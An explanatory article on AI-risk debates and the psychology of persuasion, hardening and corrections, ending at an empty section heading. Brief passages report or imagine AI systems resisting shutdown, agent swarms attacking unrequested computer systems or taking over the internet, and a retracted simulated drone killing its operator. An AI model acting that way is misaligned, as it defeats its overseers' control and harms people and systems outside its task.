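# How public disputes over AI risk change or harden opinion

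## What it means for a public dispute to change or harden opinion

The public dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and how much attention that possibility deserves compared with the harm AI already does. AI risk, broadly defined, is the possibility that AI causes serious harm of any kind, from a biased hiring program to a war. Existential risk is the narrower possibility that humans go extinct or permanently lose control over their future. Researchers, company leaders, journalists and politicians have argued about both before a mass audience since 2023. Researchers can measure whether these arguments shift people's opinions, and in which direction, if they first define what counts as a shift.

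### The positions

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, is among the best-known people warning that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to such a catastrophe. People could use AI to build weapons such as new pathogens, or a very capable system could pursue goals that clash with human interests. Such a system could resist attempts to shut it down, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.

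Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview. She does not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues similarly in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, and adds that people would have other, comparably powerful AI systems on their side in any fight.

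Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion that suits people who invest heavily in AI companies. Natasha Lennard makes the same charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), pointing out that company leaders renewed their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

The charge of distraction depends on claims about cause and effect, and Swoboda and colleagues tried to test them. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI. The release of ChatGPT, they argue, is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry, and more money could in any case pay for work on present and future harms alike. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause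 in AI development.)

Many people hold more than one of these views at once. Mitchell also thinks the focus on extinction draws attention from more important things. So does the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, who considers the present harms real and the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wants governments to confront immediate risks and the threat to human existence together, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Those who warn also disagree with each other about what to do.

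### From the 2023 statement to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. The journal *Nature* soon responded with an editorial against "fearmongering narratives". The philosopher Huw Price attacked the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

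In Washington, President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The mood also changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then given way to talk of opportunity, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

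Public warnings of AI catastrophe returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly, citing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two days later, Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Yet by the end of the month, he and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal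 controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland replied on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for a deal with China.

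### Belief, attitude, certainty and behaviour

A public dispute over AI risk can change a person's beliefs, attitudes, certainty or behaviour. A belief is what someone takes to be true or likely, such as that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century. An attitude, in the strict sense, is being for or against something, such as a law that puts outside inspectors in AI companies. Certainty is how sure the person is of a belief or attitude. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition, voting or turning down a job, though surveys can usually record only what people say they would do. The usual umbrella term, "attitude change", means a measured shift in what a person believes, favours or is willing to do.

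Suppose a polling firm interviews Ruth, an invented pharmacist in Ohio, in August and again in October. In August she puts the chance of extinction at 5%. She is neutral about the inspectors, at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and rates her certainty at 2 out of 7. She has never contacted a politician about AI.

Over the autumn, her belief might change without her attitude changing. For example, she might hear Hubinger's estimate and raise her own to 10%, but stay neutral about inspectors because she doubts that the government would choose good ones. Or she might read about AI-assisted hacking of hospitals and come to favour inspectors strongly, while her estimate of extinction stays at 5%. She might watch a televised debate, hear the sceptic say what she already thought, and come away with the same 5% estimate and a certainty of 6. Or she might sign a friend's petition for inspectors out of friendship,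 with all her other answers the same as in August.

A survey with one question would detect at most one of these changes, and might misidentify it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up often. Only 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction. Some thought AI was dangerous but objected to comparing it with nuclear war. A campaigner who assumed that everyone who disagreed doubted the risk would spend effort arguing about the probability of extinction with people who objected to how the statement ranked it.

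Swoboda and colleagues note that writers on both sides of the dispute use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were interchangeable. If two polls use different terms, they may record different opinions even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Hardening, polarization and the party gap

A view hardens when it becomes more extreme, more certain or more resistant to later arguments after a dispute. If Ruth hears a warning and lowers her estimate of the risk from 5% to zero, her view has become more extreme. If she stays at 5% but becomes more certain, her view has also hardened, though a poll of probabilities wouldn't show it. Resistance takes the most work to detect, because someone has to give Ruth another argument and see whether she moves less than similar people who never followed the dispute. Hardening isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who checks the evidence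 carefully and grows surer has hardened too. People who warn of the risk can harden as easily as people who doubt it.

Hardening happens to individuals, whereas polarization happens when the average views of groups move further apart. The most important groups in American polling are the parties, and the party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Polarization differs from a shift of the whole public in one direction, and from people changing party, which can widen the gap without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

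| What happens | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Party gap | Everyone in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 45% |
| The whole public shifts | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 60% |
| The parties change their minds in opposite directions | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 45% |
| Twenty people switch parties and nobody changes their mind | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 45% |

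In the last row, ten Republicans who support the rules become Democrats and ten Democrats who oppose them become Republicans, perhaps because of abortion or taxes. The poll results are exactly the same as in the row above. To tell the two cases apart, a pollster has to interview the same people twice, in a panel survey, but most polls draw a new sample each time. The gap can also widen when both parties move in the same direction. If Democratic support had risen from 50% to 70% and Republican support from 40% to 45%, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 25 even though both parties had become more supportive of the rules.

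### How experiments and surveys measure change

The simplest way to look for an effect is to measure opinion before and after an event, but other things that happen between the two measurements can also change it. Franzen quotes the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who said a September 2026 poll showed "a year's worth of changing attitudes about AI in one week". The polling firm, Blue Rose Research, is aligned with the Democrats, and a think tank had criticised its earlier AI questions as leading. Even two flawless polls could not have separated the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Hubinger's number, or either from the effect of the news coverage around them.

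A controlled experiment avoids this problem by comparing people over the same period. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 adults and has a computer randomly split them into two halves. This random assignment makes the halves alike on average in age, party, prior opinion and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. One half reads a warning about AI. The other, the control group, reads something unrelated, such as an article about gardening. Both then answer the same questions. That week's news reached both groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

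If 52% of those who read the warning support inspectors, against 46% of the control group, the effect is 6 percentage points. That is a relative increase of about 13%, and press reports often confuse percentage points with per cent. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 10.

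Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and for that researchers use a standardised effect size. They subtract the control group's average from the other group's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

effect size = (average after the message − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If readers of the warning average 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the control group averages 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call that small. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the warning would score higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

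An average effect can hide hardening. If a warning raises concern by half a point among people who were already worried and lowers it by half a point among an equal number of doubters, the average effect is zero even though the two groups have moved further apart. Researchers can detect this only if they know each person's view from before the experiment, so the more useful designs combine a first measurement with a control group. A weakness of these designs is that participants usually read one message, alone, and answer minutes later, whereas in a real dispute the other side replies.

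### Forecasts and falsehoods

Most research on corrections starts from a claim that the researchers know to be false, such as that vaccines cause autism. They can then score each answer as right or wrong and tell whether a correction brought people closer to the truth. The central claims about AI catastrophe are forecasts, so researchers can't score answers about them this way. Price accepts that the probabilities are imprecise, contested and based on experts' judgement, with major figures on both sides.

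Waiting will not soon settle disagreements about extinction risk. Suppose one person shares Hubinger's view and puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, while another puts it at one in ten thousand. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first person will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second nearly 100%, so survival would barely favour the second view. Shorter forecasts are somewhat easier to check. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and in 2027 people will be able to use evidence to argue about whether he was right.

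Some claims in the dispute are about ordinary facts, and research on corrections applies directly to them. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but rebuked people who spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Several of Rethink Priorities' respondents said that AI can only do what people program it to do, which is a mistake about how the technology works. In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed ways to counter misinformation about superintelligent AI as well.

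Price argues that even with no known right answer to check the two sides against, the heavier burden of proof falls on those who would set the risk aside. His reason is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough ceiling for an acceptable risk to the species. One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything if someone described a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny, but sceptics such as Mitchell reject those estimates.

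Even someone who accepts Price's rule learns from it only how to act on a probability, not which probability to hold. This affects how we interpret experiments. A correction about vaccines has clearly failed if people who see it become more convinced of the false claim. But if Ruth reads a warning about AI and lowers her estimate from 5% to 2%, she may be resisting an unwelcome message, or she may have noticed that the argument was weak.

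## Theories of why one argument persuades some people and hardens others

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why someone like Ruth might hear a warning about AI and become less worried. She might prefer a comfortable conclusion, want to agree with the people around her, follow the leaders of her party, or distrust the speaker. A campaigner would need to respond differently in each case. For example, a speaker she trusts could help if distrust is the problem, but might do little if she wants to believe that everything will be fine.

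### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's identity or wishes. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 essay that people do this, and researchers since then have distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal tend to choose evidence and ways of reasoning that lead to the answer they want. An engineer at an AI company might want to believe the work is safe, and an activist who has spent years warning about AI might want to believe the danger is real.

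The idea became central to political science after Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published experiments in 2006 on gun control and affirmative action. The political scientist Alexander Coppock reviews them in a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019). The participants, all undergraduates, rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent more time reading and criticising arguments for the other side. When they could choose what to read, they favoured sources that agreed with them. Taber and Lodge concluded that these habits make people's views more extreme even when both sides' arguments are equally available. If they are right, someone who doubts AI is dangerous will look for flaws in a warning about it, find some, and may come away with a firmer view. Someone committed to the view that AI is dangerous may also become firmer in it after hearing a reassuring argument.

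### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan of Yale University argues in his theory of cultural cognition that people protect their ties to their group by interpreting evidence about risks in ways that keep them in agreement with others who share their values. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, argue that this makes sense for each individual, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. They suggest that a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change might find that colleagues stop talking to him. But if everybody reasons this way, the public may fail to recognise a danger to everyone.

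Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also measured how much people favoured social hierarchy over equality, and individual self-reliance over collective responsibility. People in the top half on both measures rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and people in the bottom half on both rated it at 7.4.

The disagreement was largest among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers, where it should have been smallest if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12). The same thing happened when people rated nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and at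 explaining away the rest.

Kahan had also studied how people decide what experts think. With Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, he gave a national sample descriptions of scientists with impressive credentials and varied the position each scientist took. People were much more likely to call a scientist an expert if the position fitted their own worldview. This would be a problem for anyone who relies on expert signatures, as the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement did, because each side may count only the experts who agree with it.

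### Cues from party leaders

Most people never study an issue such as AI regulation closely, so they need a shortcut to an opinion. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that they largely take their opinions from politicians and other prominent figures. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people first receive a message, and those who follow politics receive more of them. They then accept it unless they notice that it clashes with their values, which they often judge from elite cues, or signals about which position people on their side hold. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

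Zaller's model predicts that if both parties' leaders support a policy, the people who follow politics most closely will support it most, whatever their party. If the leaders disagree, it predicts that those people will divide most sharply, because they know which messages come from their own side. People who pay moderate attention may be the easiest to persuade, since they hear the message but often don't notice which side it comes from. The model could also explain why Kahan found the widest gaps among people who knew the most science, if they also followed politics more closely.

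Some experiments support the idea that people respond to division among leaders. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2013 experiment in which James Druckman and two co-authors gave people arguments about oil drilling and immigration. Participants moved towards their own party's position only when the researchers described the parties as polarized on the issue. If the same holds for AI, an argument that persuades people in both parties today could divide them after their leaders take sides.

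### Bayesian updating with unequal trust

People can also move in opposite directions without any wish to reach a particular answer. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, describes how someone should revise a belief on receiving new evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Evidence makes the claim more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

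Suppose two people, Owen and Marta, both put the chance that AI poses a certain danger at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They hear the head of an AI company warn about it. Owen thinks company heads dislike inviting regulation, so he considers the warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. His odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%. Marta thinks a company with a dangerous product would keep quiet, while one with an ordinary product would exaggerate its power to impress investors. She considers the warning half as likely if the danger is real, so her odds become 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or a probability of about 11%.

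Both applied the rule correctly, so their moving apart does not prove that either is biased. One of them may still be wrong about how company heads behave. If they hear a second warning and treat it as independent of the first, Owen rises to 80% and Marta falls to about 6%. The gap between them grows from 39 percentage points to 74, even though both have heard the same warnings.

Ordinary distrust would not have this effect. If Marta thought that company heads issue warnings regardless of the facts, her likelihood ratio would be 1 and she would stay at 20%. She would become less worried only if she took the warning as a sign that the danger is false. Coppock's example of a more typical doubter is a climate sceptic who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. The sceptic thinks there is a 99% chance that a scientific report would announce warming if climate change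 is real, and a 98% chance if it is not. After reading such a report, the sceptic puts the chance that climate change is real at 1.01%, a shift far too small for a survey to detect.

Bayes' rule can also produce the habits that Taber and Lodge observed. The sceptic might think that only 5% of studies are good, and expect good studies to find that climate change is a hoax. In Coppock's calculation, this person would give a study that finds climate change is real a 0.05% chance of being good, and one that finds it is a hoax a 51% chance. The sceptic would then naturally spend more effort criticising the first study. This reasoning is consistent, even though it starts from badly wrong beliefs.

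### Separating bias from distrust

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses a model that combines the two explanations. In terms of odds, it adds a third factor to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. For someone swayed by motive, it is above 1 when they find the conclusion attractive and below 1 when they find it unattractive. Marta's fall to 11% could come from a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and a motive factor of 1, or from a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as Owen's, and a motive factor of 1/8. Someone who knows only her starting and final probabilities can't tell which.

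Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in a 2019 review that this is the main difficulty with research on climate opinion. They concluded that the evidence fits motivated reasoning no better than it fits the explanation that people want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. When sceptics dismiss a climate report, for example, they may dislike its conclusion or may already have distrusted its authors. Researchers can tell these reasons apart only by measuring or controlling how informative people think the report is.

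Thaler designed an experiment in which the likelihood ratio was 1. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on topics such as crime and gun laws, giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or one that it was lower, and had to guess whether its source was always right or always wrong. Since they had judged both answers equally likely, neither message gave them any information about the source.

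Even so, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source. The difference was statistically clear on eight of nine political topics, and a replication a year later had similar results. The messages also tended to push people's own answers further from the average, although they contained no useful information. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but the effect was modest. If the ratings centred on 50%, a 9-point difference would correspond to motive factors of about 1.2 and 0.83. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a factor of 0.83 would take Marta from 20% to about 17%.

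Some people may be more prone than others to believe what they would prefer to be true. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, ran a laboratory experiment in which several explanations could account for the same evidence. Most participants weighed the explanations against each other, and a financial reason to prefer one answer had almost no effect on their beliefs. A substantial minority picked the explanation that fitted best and ignored the others. Among them, the financial incentive raised belief in the preferred answer by about 8 percentage points.

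Researchers have also tested Kahan's claim that people who reason well are the most biased. In an experiment he published later, participants read a table of numbers about whether gun control reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the correct answer suited their politics, but lost this advantage when it didn't. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political issues. People who were good with numbers did better whichever side the answer favoured.

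Stagnaro and colleagues did find that participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Most of this difference remained after the researchers controlled for what people already believed about the issue. Kahan therefore seems to be right that political identity affects how people read evidence, but the claim that skill makes this worse has much weaker support. His climate survey doesn't establish it, because the people who scored highest may simply have heard more from their own side.

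The bias also does not appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) had 1,114 people interpret data on subjects including masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate, whichever conclusion the data supported.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock finds that different groups rarely respond to the same information in different directions. People usually move towards the argument they have read, and by similar amounts, whatever their party, age or education. He calls this persuasion in parallel.

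In one experiment, Coppock and two co-authors randomly assigned people to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. They tested about 1,000 people recruited online, and separately tested journalists, lawyers and others who worked around politics. On a seven-point scale of support, Republicans started more than a point above Democrats in the online sample and about 2.5 points above them among the professionals. In both samples, Democrats and Republicans who read the article supported the tax by roughly half a point to a full point more than members of their own party who hadn't. Democrats moved towards Paul's position even though his party wasn't hidden from them.

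Persuasion experiments usually find effects of around 5 percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022), which draws on 23 randomized experiments (EGAP, *Alexander Coppock*), describes backfire as "rare to nonexistent". Experiments on corrections have mostly found the same.

Coppock argues that people became more extreme in Taber and Lodge's study because they chose what to read. Supporters of gun control mostly read arguments for it, and opponents mostly read arguments against it. If everyone's views shifted a little towards what they had read, the two groups would have moved further apart without anyone reacting against an argument.

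Coppock does not take his results as proof that people follow Bayes' rule, because any change of opinion is consistent with some likelihood ratio. The results do suggest that few people are like Marta, who treats a warning as evidence of safety. They also show how a warning can persuade people in both parties and still leave the gap between them as wide as before.

Coppock mostly studied information without the insults, party labels and disliked speakers found in real disputes. He imagines a progressive whose conservative uncle argues for a border wall over dinner. The progressive likes both the uncle and the wall less afterwards, but becomes slightly more favourable to other spending on border security. Coppock's explanation is that the progressive turns against the wall because of a group cue, now associating it with people he or she dislikes, but softens on other measures because of the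 uncle's arguments. Some experimental evidence supports separating the two effects. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) found that endorsements of vaccines divided people by party, backfired in general or had no effect, while information, when it had an effect, moved both parties in the same direction.

### Leaders who choose how far to divide the public

Zaller mainly studied how the public responds to leaders. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what opinions leaders would want the public to hold if AI made persuasion cheap, and answers with a mathematical model rather than data about real politicians.

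The model has two possible policies, and a leader needs the support of at least half the public to enact one. The leader's preferred policy can change at random from one period to the next. The leader can pay to shift public opinion in either direction, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinion then stays there until someone pays to move it again.

With these assumptions, a single leader never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer. Suppose 80% of the public supports the policy the leader wants today. If the leader wants the other policy next year, 30% of the public will have to change its mind. If support is only 50%, the leader can get either policy by persuading almost no one. The leader may therefore benefit from weakening a majority that already agrees. When persuasion is cheaper, the leader moves opinion towards an even split faster.

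Kunievsky next considers two leaders who always want opposite policies and take turns in power. An even split is now risky for the leader in power, because the rival can easily win over the few people needed for a majority. That leader may prefer to build a majority too large for the rival to overturn.

For example, suppose enacting the preferred policy is worth 1 unit and shifting opinion costs 25 times the square of the share of people moved. In the final period, moving 20% of the public costs 25 × 0.2² = 1, so the rival will not move more than that, and a majority of 70% is safe. If AI cuts the cost to 3 times the square, moving half the public costs only 0.75, and the rival can profitably overturn even unanimous support. When Kunievsky solved the model over many periods, leaders often kept large majorities in place if persuasion cost a lot, but opinion moved to an even split if it cost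 very little.

Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean an even split in public opinion, which differs from a gap between parties. If exactly half of Democrats and half of Republicans support a policy, the public is as divided as possible in the model, even though the party gap is zero. The model leaves out the possibility that leaders lose elections by taking unpopular positions. It also assumes that opinion responds to persuasion, without explaining which people resist. The model would gain support if governments with cheap tools of persuasion used them to weaken majorities that already agreed with them.

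### Observations that would separate the accounts

Bayesian updating is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because a suitable likelihood ratio can account for any response. Researchers can test it by asking people, before the warning, how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real and if it were not. Those answers determine what each person should believe after hearing it. If Marta's answers implied a ratio of 4 and her estimate still fell to 11%, distrust of the speaker could not explain the drop. The other three explanations can also be tested.

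| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones even when neither contains any information, as Thaler found | People trust both equally in such a test |
| Cultural cognition | People read the same evidence differently after learning their group's position, and more so if friends will see their answers | Group values predict nothing once researchers allow for prior beliefs and trust in the source |
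| Zaller's model of elite cues | Attentive people in both parties agree while their leaders agree, and divide first when the leaders split | The parties' supporters divide before their leaders do, or inattentive people divide most |
| Bayesian updating with unequal trust | People move as far as the likelihoods they gave beforehand imply | People depart from those likelihoods in the direction of the answer they prefer |

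## Experiments on corrections and when to make them

A correction is a message that a claim is false, with or without an explanation. If people usually move towards whatever they have just read, as Coppock finds, corrections should bring them closer to the truth. In most experiments they do, but only part of the way and often only briefly. For much of the 2010s, however, many journalists and campaigners feared that correcting people would make them believe the falsehood more strongly.

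### The warehouse fire

Psychologists first studied corrections using invented stories in which readers had no stake. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) asked 64 students at the University of Michigan to read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Each message was on its own page, and the students could not turn back.

The control group read in the fifth message that a storage closet was empty. Everyone else read that it contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Some of these students read a correction in the next message, which said that the closet had been empty. The others did not get the correction until message 12. The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered questions. Some questions were about facts, and others required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions.

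| Average per student | Corrected at once | Corrected later | Never told of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fitted carelessly stored materials | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or gas | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Students who recalled the correction | 91% | 100% | – |

Nearly everyone remembered the correction, but students who had read about the paint and gas still blamed carelessness about three times as often as the control group. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they accept that it is false.

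An immediate correction worked no better than a later one, even though it left people almost no time to draw conclusions from the false claim. A failure to revise earlier conclusions therefore could not fully explain why the claim kept influencing people. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people also go back to the false detail after learning that it is false, and use it to make sense of what they read next.

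The effect is real, but the early experiments may have exaggerated it. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the warehouse study with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the false claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the false claim, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The effect size was 0.69, less than half the 1.52 in a version Johnson and Seifert published in 1994.

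Laurent and colleagues also discuss a 2019 experiment in which a control group read a correction that mentioned paint and gas cylinders, but not the original claim. These people blamed the paint and gas as often as those who had read both messages. So part of the effect may come from merely mentioning an idea.

### Why memory holds on to a corrected claim

After a correction, the original claim stays in memory and competes with it, according to *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022). The paper reviews two explanations of why people often keep relying on the false claim. One is that they never properly connect the correction to the claim, so thinking of the claim doesn't remind them that it is false. The other is that they make the connection but don't always retrieve it. A familiar claim comes to mind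 automatically, whereas remembering that it was false takes effort. This would explain why the false claim has more influence among older people, after longer delays, and when people have heard it more often.

False claims about causes are especially hard to correct. In a reader's mental model of the fire, the paint and gas explain the explosions and toxic fumes, so a correction that removes them leaves both unexplained. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, describe a suggestion that readers would rather keep a detail they know to be false than accept a story with a gap in it.

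In 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its human operator for interfering with its mission. He soon said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. Someone who remembers both the story and the correction might still picture the drone when a pollster asks about military AI.

### How the backfire effect became famous

The continued influence effect means that a correction works less well than it should. A backfire effect is worse because the correction leaves people believing the false claim more than before. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea famous. It reports experiments from 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest.

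The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and a random half of the articles contained a correction. In the first experiment, 130 students read a speech by President George W. Bush suggesting that Saddam Hussein could have passed weapons to terrorists. The correction described the official American report that found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

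A second round with 197 students had mixed results. A correction of Bush's claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives. Of those who read the correction, 67% agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who did not. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked for moderates and conservatives but had no effect on liberals. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. In all, they found backfire in two of five experiments.

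The first result depended on only 33 conservatives, so different answers from a handful of students would have removed it. Nyhan and Reifler attributed the backfire to the kind of motivated reasoning that Taber and Lodge had described. They doubted that distrust of the media was the cause, because people who merely distrusted a news report would ignore it, and because in the second round it made no difference whether an article appeared to come from Fox News or *The New York Times*.

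A much larger trial, published in 2014 by Nyhan, Reifler and two co-authors, seemed to confirm the danger. In it, 1,759 American parents read either a control text or one of four messages promoting the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. Photographs of sick children increased the belief that vaccines cause autism, and a dramatic story about a baby with measles increased the belief in serious side effects.

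The correction, which explained that there is no evidence of a link between the vaccine and autism, reduced belief in the link. The parents with the least favourable views of vaccines accepted this fact too, but the correction cut the share of them who were very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%, perhaps because they called other worries about vaccines to mind.

Reports of this research soon went far beyond the results. ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs. In *Misinformation and Fact checking*, their early guide for journalists, Nyhan and Reifler listed repeating a false claim among the habits likely to worsen misperceptions. Baum also took the backfire effect into account when giving advice in 2018 on misinformation about superintelligent AI.

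### Large studies fail to find it

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested which corrections backfire and found none that did. They began during the 2016 election, according to *No, We're Not Living in a Post-Fact World* (Porter and Wood 2020). Participants read a misleading statement by a politician from one party or the other, and a random half also read a correction based on neutral data. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter 2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 topics. They chose the kinds of divisive issues on which backfire seemed most likely.

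Party loyalty still affected how people responded to corrections. The two researchers told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. People whose own side was corrected changed their beliefs less, but their beliefs generally became more accurate.

Vaccine research followed a similar course. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, compared three ways of promoting vaccination and reported that they often backfired. For instance, a week after reading a list of myths and facts, people believed the myths more than a control group did. The researchers proposed that repeating a myth makes it familiar and that people mistake familiarity for truth. A later experiment, *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), did not reproduce the result.

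Nyhan has since changed his mind about how much backfire matters. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls such effects extremely rare in practice. The conservatives of 2005 may have reacted unusually because they cared so much about the war, or the result may have been a fluke in a small sample. Either way, fear of backfire is a poor reason for either side in the AI dispute to leave a factual error uncorrected.

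### How much corrections help, and for how long

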